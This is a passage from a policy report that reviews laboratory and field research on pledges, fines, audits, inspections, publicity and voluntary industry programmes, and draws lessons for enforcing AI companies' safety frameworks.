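These results seem to conflict with Ostrom's, where groups with no power to punish mostly kept their agreements. One difference is that her players talked freely, settled on a joint plan and met again after every round, so anyone who cheated had to listen to the others' complaints. Barrett and Dannenberg's students exchanged numbers through a computer and played only once for real, after three practice rounds with different partners. Grades given at the end could influence their play only if they cared in advance what the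 others would think.

Other experiments suggest that the form of communication matters. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, review earlier work and report that non-binding pledges usually failed to raise contributions. They cite a 2010 review by Balliet as evidence that free conversation improves cooperation. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels in which groups did better when they proposed a single commitment for everyone than when each member chose a separate one. Safety frameworks resemble the less successful arrangement, since each company sets its own thresholds.

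### Fines for breaking a self-chosen pledge

Adding a fine may not solve this problem. Del Ponte and colleagues tested fines online with 371 participants in Singapore, in groups of three. Each participant chose how much to produce. Producing more earned more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. In some versions, each participant pledged to stay below a limit they chose, the group voted on the pledges, and each person then decided whether to join the agreement. In the versions with fines, anyone who joined and then exceeded their limit paid 8 units of the game's currency for each excess unit produced.

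| Version (without peer evaluation) | Average production | Average pledge | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | none | none |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 90% |
| Pledges with fines | 24.0 | 26.3 | 98% |

The fines increased compliance but did not reduce production. The group would have done best if each participant had produced 19.2 units, but the limits participants pledged were, on average, higher than what they produced. Even without fines, only a third of the pledges by people who joined were below what they had produced in the opening rounds, before pledging began. Del Ponte and colleagues also had some participants award one another reputation points, which did not reduce production either.

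Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described this pattern in treaties, where compliance is high because the promises require little change. A law that penalises an AI company for breaking its own safety framework could similarly produce high compliance with a framework that requires little change, unless someone also judges whether the framework is adequate.

### Punishment by peers

Punishment can have a much larger effect when players do not choose their own standard. In Fehr and Gächter's game, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then pay to reduce someone's earnings. The first punishment point cost one token and cut the other student's earnings for the round by 10%, and further points gradually cost more. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

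| Groups | Without punishment, all rounds | With punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New members each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

When students who had played without punishment began rounds that allowed it, contributions jumped in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The threat alone was enough to raise contributions, and it was credible because many students were willing to pay to punish. Some did so even in the last round of a version in which nobody met the same person twice, when they had nothing to gain. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders.

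In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it, since both the fines and the cost of imposing them reduced earnings. Punishment left groups with fixed members better off from the fourth round, and groups whose members changed every round better off from the ninth. An experiment of only two rounds would therefore have found that punishment did more harm than good.

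In some societies, students punished high contributors as much as low contributors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, compared 16 groups of participants around the world and found this "antisocial punishment" in some groups, while others punished only low contributors. It was sometimes strong enough to cancel the benefit of punishment for cooperation. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* contrasts students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, who quickly learned to cooperate, with those in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many of whom paid to punish generous players. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, though a correlation across 16 groups cannot establish the cause.

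A scheme that let AI companies penalise one another would carry a similar risk, because companies could use it against a competitor whose stricter safety practices made them look bad. An independent body that decided on penalties would have less reason to do this.

Whether punishment helps also depends on details of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the public-goods game across 360 versions with 7,100 participants. The effects of many features depended on other features. For example, how much a longer game increased the benefit of punishment depended on whether players could communicate. Statistical models built from the data predicted the results of new experiments better than experts did. This is a reason to distrust confident guesses, including those of experts, about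 how punishment would work among AI companies.

### Size and graduation of penalties

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished those who contributed less more heavily, without being told to. In groups with fixed members, those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, while those close to the average received few. After 89% of the punishments in these groups, the punished student contributed more in the next round.

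Graduated penalties can also rise with repeated breaches. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compared penalties that depended on a player's past record with uniformly strict ones. The graduated penalties worked better in the long term. Letting players choose their own penalty system had less consistent benefits.

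In the experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues review, automatic fines increased contributions when they were large enough to make free riding unprofitable. Smaller fines had no significant effect in two experiments and increased contributions in one. These results broadly agree with the deterrence calculation.

The effect of disapproval alone tends to fade. According to the same review, Masclet and colleagues found in 2003 that symbolic punishment raised contributions only briefly, while monetary punishment had a longer effect. *Institutions influence preferences* (Rodríguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas, 2007) describes a similar decline in a common-pool game where players could vote on a fine. In groups that voted against the fine, cooperation still rose at first but later declined. An AI company's good conduct in the months after a summit would therefore be weak evidence that it will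 keep its promises for years.

### Differences between students and companies

The stakes in these games were tiny. Fehr and Gächter's student participants earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including a show-up fee, while an early model release could be worth millions of dollars to a company. Ostrom's results suggest that temptation matters, since the share of broken agreements rose from 5% to 13% when players had more tokens to invest. The players also decided only for themselves, whereas an executive who feels bound by a promise may have to answer to investors who never made it.

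Concern for reputation, however, may make companies more likely to cooperate than these players were. Most of the players decided anonymously and had no reputation to protect after the session, while a company that breaks a public promise does so under its own name and may lose customers or staff.

That pressure depends on someone discovering the breach, which was much easier in the laboratory than when a company skips an internal test. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment saw every pledge and every contribution, in the same units. Even the players in Ostrom's talk experiments, who saw only totals, knew after each round whether someone had cheated.

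## Field studies of audits, inspections, fines and publicity

Regulators rarely see a breach as it happens. They depend on reports, audits and inspections, which cost money and are sometimes dishonest. Economists have studied factories and workplaces to measure the effect of each part of follow-up.

The field studies vary in the strength of their evidence. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign firms to a treatment by chance, so any difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the treatment. In a natural experiment, they look for a rule or an accident that sorted similar firms almost by chance. In a modelling study, they estimate how firms make decisions and calculate what those firms would have done under rules that nobody tried.

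All but two of these studies concern firms that had a legal duty to comply and whose breaches inspectors could measure, for example by sampling waste water. Of the two exceptions, one concerns parents at day-care centres and the other concerns colleges that raised their prices. Most AI commitments are neither legally binding nor measurable in this way. The studies can therefore help in choosing a method of follow-up, but they provide little evidence on whether a pledge would change a company's conduct without follow-up.

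### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their outside auditors, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules allowed the regulator to disqualify an auditor for a false report and close a plant that sent no report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many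 auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Chance put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 stayed under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
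3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

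Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that only 41% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, so plants appeared to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

| Measure | Old system | New rules |
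|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

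About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points from 57%, which could easily be due to chance.

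The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, apparently because honest audits raised the expected penalty mainly for them. According to the regulator's records, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. If the auditors had reported to a body with no power to act, the plants might not have cleaned up at all.

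The result on pollution is less secure than the result on honesty. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations. The trial also lasted only two years, so auditors and back-checkers had little time to start colluding.

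Because the experiment tested all four changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher pay and still invent the readings. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the work.

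These findings give reason to worry about letting AI companies choose and pay their own reviewers. But back-checks may be harder to apply to AI than the payment rules. An engineer with the right equipment can sample the same chimney ten days later. A second reviewer could rerun a safety test on the same AI model, but might reasonably disagree with the first about whether the safeguards were "sufficient".

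### More frequent inspections

Another remedy is to inspect plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the same regulator that doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the plants itself. Compliance rose only slightly.

To explain this randomised result, the researchers modelled how the regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. Half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute the most could receive ten. The extra random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. Inspecting a mild violator probably had little effect because, as the audit experiment showed, this regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations.

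In the model's simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The experiment did not measure this difference directly. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

Inspections had a clearer effect on workplace safety in the United States. California's safety agency randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. They found no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to close.

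The comparison was not fully random, despite the title. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its targets, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by features such as industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate in a review also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

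The same three researchers later found a better test in inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had allocated at random. The inspections were part of a programme for the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, particularly those with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a page from the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This result is similar to the California estimate and makes it more believable.

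Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. Like the Gujarat simulations, this modelled result supports targeted inspections over random ones, provided that the inspector has useful data on past conduct.

An AI regulator would start with much less data of this kind. But only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, so it could inspect all of them and use targeting only to choose which models or procedures to examine. Some random checks would still be useful, because a company that can predict which tests an inspector will examine can neglect the others.

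### Publicity about a breach

OSHA's press releases also gave researchers an unusual chance to separate the effect of publicity from that of a fine. From 2009, the agency's regional offices issued one to local news outlets and trade publications when a workplace's penalty exceeded a cutoff. Two regions had done so since 2002. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research. A workplace fined just below the cutoff had probably behaved much like one fined just above it, but was less likely to appear in the news.

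In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to study how publicity about one workplace affected others in the same sector. He counted the violations inspectors found at those other workplaces over the next three years. The table gives the estimates from his online appendix, with percentages calculated from his figures.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Usual violations per inspection | Estimated change after a press release |
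|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 2.3 | −1.68 (−73%) |
| Within 10 km | 2.3 | −0.84 (−37%) |
| Within 25 km | 2.2 | −0.81 (−37%) |
| Within 50 km | 2.2 | −0.66 (−30%) |

The 73% figure needs some care because OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Workplaces near a firm fined just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection, or about 17% fewer, than those near a firm fined just below it. Johnson divided this difference by the 24-point increase to estimate the effect of an actual press release. The method is standard, but it magnifies any error in the original comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations per inspection, and its upper end exceeds the baseline average of 2.3.

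Johnson's best-known result is that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. *'Regulation by Shaming'*, a trade magazine article in Safety+Health, explains the arithmetic. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA inspected about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles (50 km), and violations there were 30% lower. A separate 2010 study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. These figures make one press release equivalent to about 194 inspections (311 × 30 ÷ 48), close to Johnson's figure, which may use unrounded numbers.

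The comparison is therefore calculated from two studies. It also counts the effect of publicity on neighbouring workplaces but ignores any effect an inspection may have on them. If news of an inspection spreads by word of mouth, one press release has the effect of fewer than 210 inspections. The press releases also depended on inspections to find the violations they announced.

The improvement had not clearly faded by the third year, unlike the effect of symbolic disapproval in the laboratory. Employers also complied better with rules that the publicised firm had not broken, so they were not simply learning which rules OSHA was enforcing. A press release led to an estimated 1.77 fewer violations per inspection within 10 km in counties where unionised workplaces were more common, and to almost no change where they were less common. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid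 costly reactions from their workers.

The publicised workplaces also had fewer violations when inspectors returned. But the difference was smaller, and could be due to chance, when Johnson left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents. The evidence that publicity deters other firms is stronger than the evidence that it improves compliance at the publicised firm.

Publicity does not always change behaviour. In 2011 the US Department of Education began listing the colleges with the largest increases in tuition and in net price. Baker's *Name and Shame* compared colleges on either side of the cutoff for inclusion and found no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment. Students therefore seem not to have avoided the listed colleges, whereas unionised workers could use news of a violation to demand safer conditions.

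An AI company might have most to fear from researchers who could leave for a rival, or from business customers who need to trust its products. But a news story that a company may have broken a voluntary pledge has less authority than OSHA's press releases, which announced an official finding and a substantial fine. The company can also dispute both the facts and the meaning of the pledge.

### Fines that deter and fines that become prices

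A fine can also influence companies that did not receive it. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, examined water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They estimated that an additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill.

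Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation: managers who see it fine one plant expect it to fine others. Studies that look only at the punished plant would therefore miss most of the benefit. In their data, sanctions without a monetary penalty had no detectable effect on compliance, which is a reason not to rely on the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid if nobody expects the regulator to escalate.

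Regulators chose when to impose fines, so the study was not an experiment. A state might start fining plants while also tightening enforcement in other ways, or after an unusually bad year that would have been followed by a better one anyway. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but cannot remove them, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

In AI, one fine could quickly influence the whole industry, because there are few leading developers and they watch one another closely. But the mills had similar legal duties, so they could learn what to expect from a fine at another mill. AI companies' frameworks differ, so if one company were fined for breaking a precise promise, a rival might respond either by keeping its own promises or by making them vaguer.

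A small fine can increase the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Some parents collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee for a child was 1,400 shekels.

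Lateness at these six centres rose over the following weeks to about twice its original level. It did not rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres abolished the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed high.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have feared an unspecified reaction if they were late too often, and the fine showed them that the consequence was mild. Or they may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, but stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. Either would explain why abolishing the fine did not reduce lateness, since parents would still know how much lateness the centre tolerated, or would still see the extra time as a service rather than a favour.

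The experiment was small and tested a single, very low fine, so it cannot show how large a fine has to be before it deters. The parents were also individuals, and guilt may restrain companies less. But the explanation about information still applies to companies. As long as no law sets a penalty for breaking an AI safety pledge, a company has to guess how the government and the public would react, and it may fear something worse than a fine. A law with a low maximum fine could reassure the company that the penalty would be small, unless the regulator can also impose heavier measures or the company expects to lose business.

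### Penalties that rise with repeated violations

Gujarat's regulator imposed harsher penalties for larger violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also considers a plant's past record when it enforces the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Plants with serious or repeated violations become "high priority violators" and face closer scrutiny and larger fines until they fix their problems.

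For example, after the EPA classified one plant as a high priority violator, it fined the plant twice as much for a minor pollution release in 2012 as it otherwise would have. The extra scrutiny and higher fines continued through several more releases. The plant then made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what a large number of plants would have done under uniform fines, which one plant's history cannot show. They used records of inspections, violations, fines and investments to work out how the EPA's treatment of a plant depended on its past. They then modelled the choice that a plant in violation faces every quarter, which is whether to pay to reduce its pollution now or wait and risk further inspections, higher fines and high priority status.

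The records show when plants invested, but not what the investment or the scrutiny cost them. The researchers therefore estimated the costs that best explain the plants' choices, allowing these costs to differ between plants. For example, if plants often invest soon after they become high priority violators, the estimated cost of that status is high compared with the cost of the investment.

They used these costs to simulate an EPA that ignored a plant's history. If the EPA collected the same total in fines without escalating them, pollution damage would be 164% higher. To keep damage at its actual level without escalation, fines would have to rise by 519%, to about six times their original amount. As in Harrington's theory, plants invest to avoid future penalties, and a plant that invests in time never pays the largest fines.

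These figures are the most direct estimate of what graduated penalties add, but they come from a simulation, not an experiment that randomly assigned plants to escalating or uniform fines. The result depends on managers knowing roughly how the EPA treats repeat offenders and planning for the future as the model assumes, which the students who tested Harrington's scheme did only in part. The model does not rest on theory alone, because its costs are based on how real plants behaved.

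The value of escalation also depends on how often a regulator can observe a breach. A plant may exceed its emission limits several times a year, while an AI company may release only a few major models. An AI regulator would have to base a company's compliance record on duties that arise more often, such as reporting incidents and fixing security flaws, and be able to verify that the company met them.

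## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

In most of the field studies, inspections and fines enforced legal duties. Programmes that companies join by choice are closer to the AI commitments, and Japan alone has several thousand of them in environmental policy. Economists have compared members with non-members to see whether joining changes what a company does. This comparison is difficult because companies that choose to join usually differ from those that do not.

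### The selection effect

The selection effect is the error of crediting a programme with good behaviour that its members would have shown without it. Suppose 100 factories of equal size are invited to join a voluntary pollution programme that has no effect. Some are about to replace old equipment, which will cut their emissions by 40% whether or not they join. The rest will cut theirs by 10%. A factory that expects a large cut has a reason to join, since it can get praise without spending anything extra.

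| | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Factories replacing equipment (40% cut) | 30 | 15 |
| Factories keeping equipment (10% cut) | 10 | 45 |
| Average cut | 32.5% | 17.5% |

Members cut emissions by 15 percentage points more than non-members, and a careless researcher would credit the programme with the difference. The opposite error happens when companies in trouble join to improve their image. If only 10 of the 40 members were replacing equipment, against 35 of the 60 non-members, members would cut emissions by an average of 17.5% and non-members by 27.5%, and a harmless programme would seem to make pollution worse.

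One way to remove the error is matching, which compares each member with a non-member that looked similar before the programme began. In the example, comparing only factories that replaced equipment gives 40% for both groups, and the false effect disappears. But matching works only if the researcher knows which factories planned to replace equipment, and companies rarely publish such plans.

A second method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. This removes the effect of constant differences, such as members having always been larger or dirtier. It would not be enough on its own for these factories, because the two groups would have changed at different rates even without the programme. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) therefore matched the factories first, then used difference-in-differences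 on the matched ones.

A third method uses an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes a company to join a programme but does not otherwise affect the pollution being measured. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow, a chemical company, facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure may lead Dow to join a programme, which also makes its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to conditions there. Researchers can then see whether plants that became members this way pollute less. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

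### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA started its first voluntary pollution programme, 33/50, which aimed to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The agency wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies. About 1,300 companies agreed to take part, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, report that the programme demanded little of companies. They did not have to set numerical targets, and they faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. Companies that joined got a certificate and a mention in the EPA's reports. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA also called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from inspections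 and companies that refused would get no extra scrutiny.

The EPA counted emission cuts from 1988, three years before any company had joined the programme. By that count the programme succeeded, since emissions reached the 50% reduction goal in 1994, a year early. But a company that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 75 tonnes in 1990 and 50 tonnes in 1995 would get credit for a cut of 50 tonnes, half of which came before the programme existed. AI commitments can mislead in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic were already red-teaming their models when they promised the White House in 2023 to do so.

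Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared chemical firms between 1991 and 1993. After correcting for selection, they concluded that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. Participation also reduced firms' current return on investment, which suggests that some of them spent money on the programme, though their expected long-run profitability rose.

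Later studies were less favourable. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied invited firms in 19 industry groups up to 1995. The programme attracted some of the most polluting firms, and their emissions fell, but Vidovic and Khanna attributed the fall to a trend independent of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found a similar result using data on individual plants. In most industries, plants whose owners had joined did not reduce releases more than other plants. In chemicals, the industry that Khanna and Damon had studied, members' pollution rose relative to non-members'.

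The studies disagree partly because their methods differ. They differ in how they treat cuts made before the programme began, which Griffiths and colleagues report as Vidovic and Khanna's main explanation for finding no effect. They also differ in which chemicals they count. Two of the 17 damage the ozone layer, and federal law was already phasing them out. Gamper-Rabindran excluded these two, since including them may make the programme appear responsible for cuts the law required. The studies also cover different periods, and one that ends in 1993 can pick up an early burst of effort by members that non-members later match.

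The studies also differ in how they count participants. The EPA recorded a company as a participant even if only one of its plants made an effort. Gamper-Rabindran had no data on individual plants' pledges, so she counted every plant of a participating company as a member, which could hide a real effect at the few plants that tried. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) used records of which plants had made their own commitments. Those plants cut releases significantly faster than others, and the effect weakened when Bi and Khanna used company-level participation instead.

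Vidovic and Khanna, however, used the same kind of records in 2011 and found no effect from the programme. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined, and compared the plants that made their own commitment with those that did not. Their comparison has a different weakness. If a company cut emissions at all its plants, including those that had made no commitment, the two groups would look alike even though the programme had worked.

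The evidence on 33/50 therefore supports at most a modest effect, far smaller than the headline figure of 50%. A recurring result, in studies cited by Griffiths and colleagues, is that plants inspected before the programme were more likely both to join it and to cut emissions as part of it. Those plants may have used the programme to improve relations with a regulator that could already fine them.

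### Responsible Care before certification

The chemical industry created its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

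The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. The codes told companies what procedures to have but set no level of performance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement for continuing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

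AI safety frameworks have much the same structure, with procedures for everyone and thresholds that each company chooses. Responsible Care is also unusually easy to study, because American factories must report their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox had ten years of this data for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They then scored each company by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that level.

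Companies that polluted more than their competitors were more likely to be members of the programme. Members were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in King and Lenox's main models. In a stricter model, which compared each firm with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

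Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone looking only at members would have seen a large improvement. King and Lenox also found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care had a benefit that comparing members with non-members cannot show.

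Gamper-Rabindran and Finger saw two problems with this analysis. Few firms joined or left during the period, so the stricter model had few membership changes to estimate from. King and Lenox had also estimated plant size in most years from production figures that the plants reported unreliably. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger collected employment figures for 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables like those in the New Jersey study to deal with selection.

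Their first results were close to those of King and Lenox. The researchers estimated, with 95% confidence, that the effect of membership on air pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, so even at best the programme reduced pollution very little. They could confidently attribute a reduction to the programme in only about 1% of members' yearly plant records. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they estimated a 15.9% increase in members' pollution. The estimate changed too much between versions to be considered precise, but they never found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

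Joining Responsible Care may have made companies pollute more because membership substituted for effort. A company that could point to the programme's logo had less need to show results, and regulators may have watched members less closely. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did not test these explanations, but they found that the effect was worse at cleaner plants than at the dirtiest ones, which may have had more to learn from other members.

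The record on accidents is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. With matching instead of instrumental variables, the estimate dropped to 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods showed one, and the programme had no outside checks or penalties at the time.

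This is the best evidence from the chemical industry that a promise without enforcement can work. It fits the programme's origin, since the companies created it after an accident and feared another. An explosion also destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas slow pollution mostly harms other people, who may never trace it to the company. Some AI risks, such as the theft of model weights, resemble an explosion in that the company has its own reasons to prevent them. It has less reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by customers if the victims could not tell which model had helped the attacker.

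### The industry adds outside certification

Lenox presented the findings again at a conference in 2002, and the trade association replied that the criticism was out of date. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association had replaced its codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

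Certification was the obvious remedy for a programme in which companies graded themselves. The rule changed on a known date and only for members, which made it a good test of whether certification worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

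This result does not prove that the effect was zero. Serious accidents are rare, so a moderate reduction would be hard to detect. Members may also have prepared for certification before 2005, which would blur the difference between the two periods. Still, neither of the two studies, which examined different outcomes using overlapping data, found the improvement the industry had promised.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified that a company had the required management system, which a company can have without polluting less. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors measured pollution and reported to a regulator that could close a plant. Verification of an AI safety framework could easily fail in the same way as Responsible Care. A reviewer might confirm that a company has a risk committee, a testing procedure and a document for each release, without checking whether the tests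 were good or the safeguards worked.

### Expulsion from the UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact, which began in 2000, penalises members that fail to report. Companies that join endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and must publish a yearly account of their progress. The Compact publicly lists companies that miss the deadline, and expels and names those that still have not reported a year later. It has expelled thousands of companies this way.

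The rule only requires members to submit a report. Nobody at the Compact verifies what a company writes, so a member with a poor record on labour rights can remain in good standing by describing its efforts every year. The penalty is easy to apply because the Compact's staff only have to notice that a report is missing. A rule to expel AI companies that published no safety framework would be just as easy to apply.

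*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, tested whether members of the UN Global Compact behaved better than non-members. (Blue is the colour of the UN flag.) It used data on almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members improved only on superficial measures of conduct. They did worse than non-members on fundamental measures that are costly to improve, such as a firm's record of harm to the environment or to human rights.

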